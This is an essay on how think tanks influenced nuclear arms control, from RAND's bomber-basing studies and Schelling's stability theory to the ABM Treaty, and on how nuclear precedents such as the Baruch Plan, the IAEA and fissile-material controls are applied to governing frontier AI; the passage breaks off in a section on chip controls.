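# How independent policy institutes influence arms control and the governance of advanced AI

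## What policy institutes are and where they enter the making of policy

A policy institute, or think tank, is a research organisation outside government that aims to inform or change public policy. Such institutes have worked on nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Their staff have proposed ideas that negotiators later wrote into treaties, worked out how one state could check whether another was keeping its promises, published estimates of arsenals that governments kept secret, and brought together experts from rival countries when official talks had stalled. Since the late 2010s, newer institutes and several of the old ones have tried to do similar work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

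### Kinds of institute

Definitions of think tanks vary. Lennon (2006), in *Why Do We Do Track Two?*, a dissertation on unofficial security talks, defines them as non-profit, nongovernmental organisations whose primary purpose is policy research and influence. Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán (2025), in *State of the Sector Report 2025*, define them as organisations that produce research and use it to influence policy, regardless of who owns them. Of the roughly 3,200 organisations in their worldwide data, 67 per cent were non-profits and 16 per cent were university institutes, but 8 per cent were governmental and 5 per cent ran for profit, so about one in eight would not meet Lennon's definition.

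The RAND Corporation, which grew out of a project that the US Army Air Forces started in 1946, is the usual example of an institute that does contract research for government. On contract work, the client chooses the question and receives the answer directly, often without publicity. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to bring technical facts into public debate and to argue for control of the weapon. General foreign-policy institutes such as Brookings in Washington and Chatham House in London are older, dating from around the First World War, and nuclear weapons are one of many subjects they study. The Brookings scholar R. Kent Weaver called such institutes "universities without students".

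Other bodies have a narrower job. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish parliament set up in 1966, is best known for its data on arsenals, military spending and the arms trade. University centres, such as Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs (now the Belfer Center), do research and train people who may later work in government. Georgetown University opened a centre that works on AI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in 2019. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford and became a separate non-profit in 2021.

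Weaver also put institutes that argue for a fixed position in a separate category. Lennon gives the Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute in Washington, as the standard example. The Arms Control Association, also in Washington, publishes a magazine that carries news reports alongside editorials in favour of disarmament. Institutes often mix roles in this way, and the same one may act as a neutral analyst on one project and a contractor on the next.

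### Arms control, disarmament and verification

In arms control, states that may remain rivals agree to limit weapons, or how they test, deploy or use them. Disarmament eliminates a class of weapons. A treaty that caps each side at 1,550 long-range warheads is arms control, and it leaves each side able to destroy the other. Many supporters value such caps for strategic stability, meaning that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Some treaties are both arms control and disarmament, such as the one in 1987 in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles.

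Verification is the technical and legal means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Inspectors visit bases, satellites photograph missile fields, and governments exchange lists of what they hold and where. A limit is worth less without these checks. In September 2025 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, offered to keep observing the numerical limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons. In the Chatham House paper *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, Messmer (2026) observes that the offer left out inspections and data exchanges, which were among the most valuable parts of the treaty.

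The main agreements since 1963 run as follows.

| Signed | Agreement | What the parties accepted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | In force |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Other states forgo nuclear weapons; the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament | In force |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Tight limits on American and Soviet defences against missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
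| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | A freeze on long-range missile launchers | Lapsed in 1977 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in August 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Cuts to 6,000 long-range warheads each | Expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No nuclear test explosions anywhere | Never entered into force |
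| 2010 | New START | A cap of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

When New START ended, the United States and Russia had no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in over fifty years. President Donald Trump had turned down Putin's offer, according to the Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and by December 2026 negotiations had not begun with either Russia or China. The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable for the dialogue (Reuters in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented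 summit*, 2026).

Whether Shenzhen counts as arms control depends on the definition. Messmer uses a broad one that includes confidence-building measures, expert dialogues and agreements about behaviour, and traces it to the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. The reasoning is that states that will not sign a treaty may still accept smaller steps, and the people involved learn how the other side sees its own security. The drawback is that governments can claim progress while their arsenals grow.

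### From agenda to implementation

A treaty begins when officials come to see something as a problem that needs action, a stage political scientists call agenda setting. They then compare options, negotiate with other governments, win approval at home (in the United States, from two-thirds of the senators voting) and carry out the treaty.

Outside institutes seem to have the most room to contribute at the start of policymaking. Lennon, who reviewed the research on American think tanks, attributes this to officials' incentives. Elected officials face the voters every two to six years, and career officials tend to defend programmes in which they have invested much of their working lives. Neither group therefore has much reason to study a danger that is still a decade away, but an institute can study it. The political scientist Alexander George thought diagnosing a problem was a more useful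 contribution than proposing a remedy, since the remedy depends on the diagnosis. North Korea, for example, will respond differently to an offer of aid if it wants nuclear weapons for its security than if it wants them as something to trade.

At the second stage, institutes supply proposals that officials can adopt with little change. Messmer, for example, suggests that states update or expand existing agreements to notify one another of missile tests, such as the one between China and Russia. The evidence behind such proposals varies. For Messmer's paper, Chatham House approached more than thirty arms control specialists in Europe and North America and received ten replies. This is a reasonable way to gather ideas, but it provides only weak evidence about which of them would work.

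Once negotiations open, governments take over, but institutes can still give delegations technical analysis or host Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival states. They can also test reactions to a policy. According to a participant whom Lennon quotes, think tank staff tried out options on European governments during the 1990s debate over NATO's enlargement, before Washington had decided. In the United States, the Logan Act limits such contacts by forbidding unauthorised citizens to deal with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Congress passed it in response to George Logan, a private citizen who went to France in 1798 and met officials who had refused to receive the president's mission.

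During ratification, the argument moves to the legislature, where institutes offer testimony, short briefings and newspaper articles. A treaty's opponents can use the same channels. The Heritage Foundation, for example, campaigned against New START in 2010. Much of this work may change few minds. In the late 1980s Carol Weiss of Harvard interviewed congressional staff and found that they used outside analysis mainly to support conclusions their member had already reached, and next most often as a warning of trouble ahead. After ratification, institutes can track whether the parties comply, point out problems the agreement has not solved, and preserve skills that ministries lose when staff move on.

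The best evidence on timing in Lennon's review comes from Andrew Rich's study of American debates on health care, telecommunications and tax. Rich found that experts had the greatest substantive influence while an issue was taking shape. As officials committed themselves to positions, research became a means of defending them, and by the final decisions interest groups with much to lose had crowded it out. None of Rich's cases concerned security, where outsiders are at a further disadvantage because officials with access to secret information can discount anyone who lacks it.

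### Epistemic communities and policy windows

The stages of policymaking show when outsiders get a hearing, but not why a government would adopt their view of a problem. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, proposed that the reason is often an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Leaders turn to such a network when they cannot tell which course would serve even their own interests, often after a shock. Its members explain the problem, help to define what the state should want, and may take posts inside the bureaucracy. They can be spread across many institutes, universities and ministries. Unlike an interest group, Haas argued, they would withdraw from the debate if evidence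 undermined their causal beliefs. In the same journal issue, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, used the idea to explain how the thinking of American experts became the basis of the ABM Treaty. Haas conceded that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts can achieve, and that politicians sometimes consult them only to justify a decision or to share the blame for it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the theory had developed little since 1992 and that most studies had looked at groups of scientists, so it is unclear how well it fits the lawyers, economists and former officials who work at many institutes.

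John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave chance a much larger role. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* built on the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams: problems that attract attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning the motives and opportunities of those in power. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three. Attention moves on quickly, so a solution may have to exist before anyone in office asks for it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them. On this account, an institute does much of its useful work years before a window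 opens, by keeping a proposal ready. A ready proposal is not enough, though. The leaders of the countries with the three largest nuclear arsenals met at the Shenzhen summit nine months after New START expired, when several institutes had already published proposals, but they adopted no limits.

### Frontier AI and who holds the knowledge

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a contract, whereas earlier systems did one task each. Developers train such a model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until its output improves. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in large data centres. Compute means that hardware and the processing it does. It interests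 people with a background in arms control because chips and data centres are physical objects that an inspector could count, whereas a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy.

Governments held most of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons. They owned the weapons, the nuclear material and the test results, and they classified nearly all of the information. Universities and private contractors ran some of the American weapons laboratories, but the state owned the work and decided who could see it. With frontier AI, companies design, train and own the models, and hold the results of their internal tests. To learn what a new model can do, officials have to ask the developer, hire people away from it, or run tests with whatever access they can get.

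In Haas's theory, a government facing uncertainty consults experts whose tie to the subject is knowledge and principle. The theory fits AI less well, because many of the best-informed people work for the firms that a policy would bind. An outside institute can offer advice free of that interest, but it may know less than the firms do. Agreements on AI are also harder to verify. Messmer argues that arms control has relied on inspectors who can look at warheads and delivery systems, and that states are unlikely to show a rival the code of their military software.

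### What "independent" might mean

An institute may be independent in its legal status, its funding, its choice of questions or its freedom to publish unwelcome findings, and few institutes are fully independent in all four. RAND is a private non-profit, but Lennon records the worry that a contractor may suspect which answer its client wants and fear losing the next contract if it gives a different one. SIPRI receives an annual grant from the Swedish government. Chatham House describes its mission as helping governments and societies, which is hard to do without some goodwill from governments. Institutes that rely on donations have to consider their donors, and staff at any institute may hope for a post in the next administration.

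More independent institutes are not clearly more influential. Rich found that officials gave more attention to institutes that work on contract than to other kinds. Lennon thinks this makes sense, since a government has reason to heed a study that it paid for and received in private. Congress offers some evidence that independence helps, because members and staff can turn to think tanks that appear to have no stake in the outcome. A reputation for independence is therefore useful to an institute even if it is undeserved. If an institute discloses who paid for a report, outsiders can look that up, but they can seldom tell whether the money changed the conclusion or only went to people who already held it.

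## How the idea of strategic stability entered nuclear policy

Researchers at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea of strategic stability in the late 1950s. By 1972 it had become the main argument for the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences. Scholars disagree about how much the researchers contributed to the treaty and whose interests the idea served.

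### Bombers that could strike back

The idea of strategic stability grew out of a study of air bases. In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases for its bombers, most of which could not reach the Soviet Union and return without them. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, led a team that reframed the question as how the bombers could survive an attack. In its 1954 report, the team argued that a surprise attack could destroy bombers parked at the overseas bases, and recommended keeping them in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force moved in that direction during the 1950s. A second report, in 1956, dealt with protecting the bombers at home.

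*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) took the argument to the public. Wohlstetter argued that a country deters an attack only with the weapons it would still have afterwards, so its ability to strike second matters more than the size of its arsenal. Most commentators then believed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving an attack was about one in a million.

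In Wohlstetter's analysis, a retaliatory force had to meet six requirements. It had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy targets that might have shelters. Every available weapon had difficulty with at least one of these. A submarine, for example, is hard for an enemy to find but may also be hard for its own commanders to contact. Spreading bombers over more bases gave only limited protection. One missile costing $16 million could destroy a squadron that cost about $500 million over five years. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated the attacker's cost advantage at roughly ten to one.

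### From the fear of attack to a theory of stability

Wohlstetter had explained why a country should protect its retaliatory weapons. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked with RAND, explained why a country might also benefit if its enemy's weapons were safe. Schelling's 1958 paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* describes two governments that would both prefer peace. Each may still attack if it fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Some protective measures could increase this fear. In November 1957 the U.S. Air Force put a third of its bombers on alert, and by April 1958 the Soviet Union was protesting American bomber flights.

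In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson traced Schelling's solution to economics. Halfway through his own paper, Schelling replaced a game-theory model with a method from Keynesian economics, in which he had trained in the 1940s. In a Keynesian model, extra spending raises incomes, which leads to more spending, and the economy settles down if each round of spending is smaller than the one before. Schelling analysed alarm between enemies in a similar way.

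As a simplified example, suppose a false alarm makes one side 10 points readier to attack, on some scale, and each side responds to any rise in the other's readiness with a rise half as large. The other side goes up by 5 points, the first by another 2.5, and so on until the first side settles 13.3 points above where it began. If each response is nine-tenths as large, the first side ends up about 53 points higher. If each side matches the other in full, their readiness grows without limit. Protected forces make the responses smaller, because a government that expects its missiles to survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

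In the summer of 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, held a study on arms control by physicists, economists and political scientists. That autumn its journal, *Daedalus*, devoted an issue to the subject. The contributors ranged from the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament.

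Schelling and Morton Halperin drew on the summer study for *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and a group of Harvard and MIT faculty discussed the work before publication. The book treats arms control as any military cooperation between enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. Cutting weapons is therefore only one way to pursue these goals, and a cut that leaves each side's remaining missiles exposed to attack could make war more likely.

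### What the Kennedy administration took up

Many of Kennedy's appointees came from RAND or from the universities around Boston. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that Schelling and Halperin's book reached members of the new administration within weeks of the inauguration. This shows that the two had access, but not what officials did differently as a result. The Eisenhower administration had already started work on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and Minuteman, which was kept in underground silos, and Kennedy sped up both.

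RAND's influence is easier to see in how Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, decided how many weapons were enough. His standard was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a full Soviet attack and then destroy a set share of the Soviet population and industry. This turned Wohlstetter's point about striking second into a budget test. McNamara's staff, several of them from RAND, used it to resist requests for more missiles, and the Minuteman force levelled off at 1,000.

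Meanwhile, Schelling was giving Kennedy very different advice. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the president read a memo in which Schelling proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should be a form of bargaining. The United States would choose targets to send a message to Soviet leaders, and destroying them would be incidental. The national security adviser recorded that the memo made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw the flaw in this approach. If the United States fired three weapons, the Soviet Union might fire six, and eventually one side would decide to strike first in earnest.

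Gavin argues that this advice conflicts with *Strategy and Arms Control*, because such bargaining exploits the risk that stability was meant to reduce. Kennedy never tried this kind of bargaining over Berlin. The Johnson administration did use Schelling's ideas about graduated pressure in bombing North Vietnam, through his friend John McNaughton at the Pentagon. The bombing failed to end the North's support for the insurgency in the South.

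### The arithmetic of silos and warheads

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying a silo. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, a silo survives only if both fail. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair destroys the silo 96 per cent of the time.

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 of its missiles can aim two warheads at each of 500 silos. It destroys 480 of the other side's missiles and faces the remaining 520 with none of its own. Aiming one warhead at each silo would destroy about 800, but the attacker would still have no missiles left and the other side would have 200, so neither plan gives a government a reason to strike first.

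If each side has 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each, an attacker can fire 200 missiles and aim two warheads at every enemy silo. This destroys 960 of the victim's missiles, leaving the victim with 40 and the attacker with 800.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 480 | 0 | 520 |
| 3 | 667 | 960 | 333 | 40 |
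| 10 | 200 | 960 | 800 | 40 |

At two warheads per silo, a missile carrying *m* warheads destroys 0.48*m* silos on average. The attacker therefore destroys more missiles than it uses if each of its missiles carries three or more warheads. Both governments can do this calculation, so in a crisis each would know that it could lose almost all its silo missiles by waiting, and that the other side had the same reason to strike first.

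This is why many analysts favoured weapons that an enemy could not easily destroy, such as missiles on submarines, and opposed putting multiple warheads on missiles in silos. A silo missile with ten warheads is both a powerful weapon and a tempting target. They worried less about multiple warheads on submarine missiles, because an attacker would have to find the submarine first.

The example leaves out that both countries also had bombers and submarines, that the victim might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, and that no government could be sure its weapons would work as well in a mass attack as in tests. The 40 surviving missiles would also carry 400 warheads, enough to devastate any country. Some strategists thought a few surviving weapons were enough for deterrence. If so, the numbers in the table matter much less, and so does a treaty to control them. Wohlstetter thought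 the balance was much more fragile. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether even large numbers of hardened missiles would be enough by themselves.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

Missile defences also looked dangerous, because they would work better against retaliation than against a first strike. A system able to stop 300 warheads would do little against a first strike of 2,000, but it would stop three-quarters of a retaliatory strike of 400. A country with such a system might therefore hope to strike first and survive, and its enemy would have reason to build more missiles or to fire early.

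McNamara argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967. Kosygin rejected the argument because he saw no harm in a weapon that protected people. The Soviet Union was then building a missile defence system around Moscow, known in the West as Galosh. Soviet policy changed over the next five years, during official talks and a series of meetings between Soviet and American scientists. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site.

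The accompanying freeze on launchers, SALT I, did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States began putting three on some Minuteman missiles in 1970, partly on the grounds that more warheads could overwhelm Soviet defences. It continued after the treaty restricted those defences, and the Soviet Union eventually put ten on its largest missile. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. The argument from stability thus prevailed on missile defence but not on multiple warheads, although the arithmetic against them was just as simple.

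### An expert community or a set of interests?

Emanuel Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that experts played a leading part in the treaty. No two countries had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to help them judge how one might start or how to prevent it. They relied on theories and models, and because these seemed scientific and technical, the people who had developed them gained authority. Adler describes the spread of arms control as a kind of evolution. American experts created the idea at RAND and in the meetings around Harvard and MIT. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations selected it over rival ideas, helped by the experts they had brought into government. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union through scientific contacts and official negotiations, until experts there shared enough of it for the two sides to agree on limits.

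Wilson's book *Strange Stability* (2025) challenges the belief that independent scientists restrained the arms race. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson said that American strategists called for protected weapons before they had a theory of stability, and later applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify policies they already preferred. Many of them also worked for weapons contractors or other military institutions, and they consistently recommended more research to make better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and as dangerous, because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage.

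The dates support Wilson on the origins of the policy. RAND's reports on protecting bombers came out in 1954 and 1956, before Schelling's 1958 paper, so the theory cannot have produced their advice. Adler's account fits missile defence better. Schelling's paper was almost a decade old when McNamara met Kosygin, and without some such theory it is hard to see why a government would agree to leave its own cities undefended.

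People also used the concept loosely. Wilson records that in 1956 the physicist Chalmers Sherwin called the balance "truly stable" when one's own cities and forces were safe and the enemy's were exposed, which is close to the opposite of what Schelling meant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* cited Wohlstetter in support of a deterrent that was "overwhelming — not marginal". In the 1970s, Soviet officials could defend the SS-20, a new missile aimed at Western Europe, as mobile and hard to destroy, qualities that American negotiators had called stabilising. Gavin reports that experts have never agreed on one definition, although they now apply the concept to cyber weapons and AI. Because the concept can support opposite policies, it cannot by itself explain why a government chose one of them.

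"Deterrence" had a similar history. According to Wilson, the word came from criminology, and lawyers brought it into the nuclear debate. Senator Brien McMahon, a former head of the Justice Department's criminal division, used it in 1951 to argue for mass-producing atomic weapons. Two years later Gordon Dean, who had worked for McMahon there, used it to argue that bombs beyond the first few thousand would add little.

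Wilson's argument about money is harder to judge. In *Strange Stability*, a review of Wilson's book, the technology and society researcher Nathan Matias (2026) retells its account of how the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin came to publish a well-known article against missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968. According to Wilson, their first draft supported the system and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it, while both men held contracts with weapons makers. This is good evidence that they were less independent than readers supposed, but it does not show that the contracts determined their view, since by Wilson's own account the editors had much to do with it.

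The financial explanation only partly fits Wohlstetter's essay. He warned readers to doubt contractors' claims, noting that the estimated cost of one missile had risen more than fiftyfold in eight years. He also criticised the government's plan to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, where they would be easy to destroy. But his remedies required large spending on new and better-protected forces.

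Opposition to missile defence is harder for Wilson's theory to explain, because contractors stood to earn a great deal from building a full system. Wilson answers that scientists could oppose deploying a weapon while still receiving funding to research it, which the book calls "development without deployment". This is plausible, and the treaty left room for such research. But if supporting a weapon and opposing it both count as signs of the same interest, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

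The reviews do not settle the matter. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) credits the book with showing that scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race. That goes further than Wilson, who told the Harvard Gazette that they sometimes served the weapons establishment without realising it. Matias, who admired the book and claims no expertise in nuclear history, reports another explanation from Commander Michael Axel's review for the US Naval Institute, which is that policymakers have to rely on experts' speculation because nuclear weapons are so rarely used. Adler had explained the experts' authority in much the same way, and that explanation would hold whether or not they had contracts.

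Wilson observes that the standard objections to disarmament were convenient for the organisations that designed weapons, but the objections may still have been right. If each side has 1,000 missiles, a country that secretly keeps another 20 gains almost nothing, but if both have promised to keep none, those 20 give it a monopoly. Fromm's inclusion in *Daedalus* also shows that people were willing to listen to advocates of disarmament in 1960. Government was much less receptive, and the officials in charge of arms control mostly favoured ideas that left the arsenals in place.

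Neither account fully explains why the two governments signed the treaty. Wilson's argument is about American institutions, so it explains little about why the Soviet Union agreed. Adler offers an explanation, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, including the cost of competing with American technology. On the American side, Gavin cites declassified records showing that President Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the main principles of stability. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told a meeting that crises had political causes and that the arms race itself had not produced them. Nixon also faced a Congress that was reluctant to pay for missile defences. In 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop the American system, and the vice-president broke the tie to save the system. The experts may have influenced senators, and the terms in which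 officials negotiated, more than they influenced Nixon.

After 1972 the United States spent heavily on the ten-warhead MX and other weapons accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Wilson's theory would predict this, since the treaty had left weapons research largely alone. Gavin instead attributes it to the American promise to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet conventional forces, made partly so that West Germany would not build its own bomb. That promise was more believable if the United States could hope to limit the damage from a Soviet reply by destroying missiles before they were launched. This meant keeping some of the capability that stability theory advised both sides to give up.

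## How nuclear models were applied to AI

In Adler's account, nuclear strategists gained authority because no leader had any experience of nuclear war. Officials who plan for very advanced AI also have little experience to guide them, and many of their advisers have looked for precedents in nuclear history. These advisers have borrowed from plans to put atomic energy under international control, from restrictions on uranium and plutonium, and from the theory of deterrence.

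### What researchers took from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out those that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to cover AI weapons. These rules favour authors who already thought the comparison worth making, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether they are right to use it.

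Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the 1940s to learn how societies first respond to a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time later. Works on international security apply ideas about deterrence and arms races. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

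Other works discuss whether AI needs its own versions of nuclear treaties and agencies. The newest ones deal with safety rules within a single country. They borrow the principle from nuclear power that a developer should have to show that its risks are below a set limit. Hatz found these works quite optimistic, perhaps because a national regulator does not need a rival country's consent.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear strategy provides terms for describing competition over AI, including how it differs from the Cold War. Nuclear history also offers warnings about policies that failed or would fail if copied. And it makes drastic proposals more acceptable to discuss, since officials in the 1940s seriously considered handing the world's most powerful weapon to an international body.

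### The plans of 1946

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, written for GovAI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the US effort to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. The consultants assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. It would place its plants in many countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. States could still run power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

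The financier Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, rewrote the plan before presenting it in June. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union a few days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the industry | The UN authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | States do; UN committees share information and oversee compliance |
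| Early steps | The United States starts handing over its bombs and plants once the authority exists | A survey of Soviet resources | All states destroy their atomic weapons within three months |
| If a state cheats | Other countries have plants on their own soil | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no veto | Penalties under domestic law; the Security Council veto remains |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of steps in Baruch's version as a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union would have given up secrets at the start, while the United States could have withdrawn later and lost little. Gromyko's version favored the Soviet Union, since only the United States had bombs to destroy. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

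Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two countries' interests conflicted around the world. By mid-1946 American officials had lost hope of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda, and Soviet officials had similar motives. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that a rival would likewise find an AI agreement unfair if it locked in one country's lead. This is sensible advice, but if Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a fairer plan would probably have failed too.

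The paper treats it as more encouraging that such radical plans became official policy at all. It suggests this can happen when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. Even hardliners may change their minds. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, accepted a cooperative approach after finding that the bomb did not help in talks with Moscow. The paper cautions that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

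The plans of 1946 also depended on one government having a monopoly it could offer to give up. Companies in several countries already develop and sell advanced AI. Some researchers have still returned to the idea. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares an expanded non-proliferation treaty, verified limits on development, and an international monopoly. It reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and turns to a monopoly as the last alternative. But a government that refuses to limit such a technology has even less reason to hand it over.

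### An "IAEA for AI"

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) recounts how the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 and governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency does not own the world's mines or reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. In return, those states can expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. An "IAEA for AI" is therefore far more modest than the plans of 1946.

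Scholars were discussing an international body for AI similar to the IAEA by 2019, but the idea's best-known supporters came from outside the research institutes. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a body in 2023. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar proposal, and Altman also suggested a national regulator like the one that licenses American nuclear power plants.

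Researchers have mostly been more cautious. Hatz found that even those who see some use in the model usually stress its limits. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is harder to track and changes quickly. The IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear in 1945. Many of these researchers would rather combine features of several bodies, such as those for civil aviation and climate science.

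The IAEA is also a difficult model for AI because it mainly inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons, not the five recognised nuclear powers. An agency meant to control the most advanced AI would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide and the most power to refuse inspections.

The idea of governing AI like nuclear technology has reached high-level politics but has not produced an agency. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A year later a candidate for UN secretary-general wanted AI regulated much like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). That month the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to set controls on their technology,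 as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. In October Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told a Russian news site that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)).

### Chips and enriched uranium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are so difficult to make that governments can slow the spread of weapons by controlling the material and the equipment that produces it. Specialised chips seem to offer a similar opportunity in AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) made this case when TSMC in Taiwan manufactured 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

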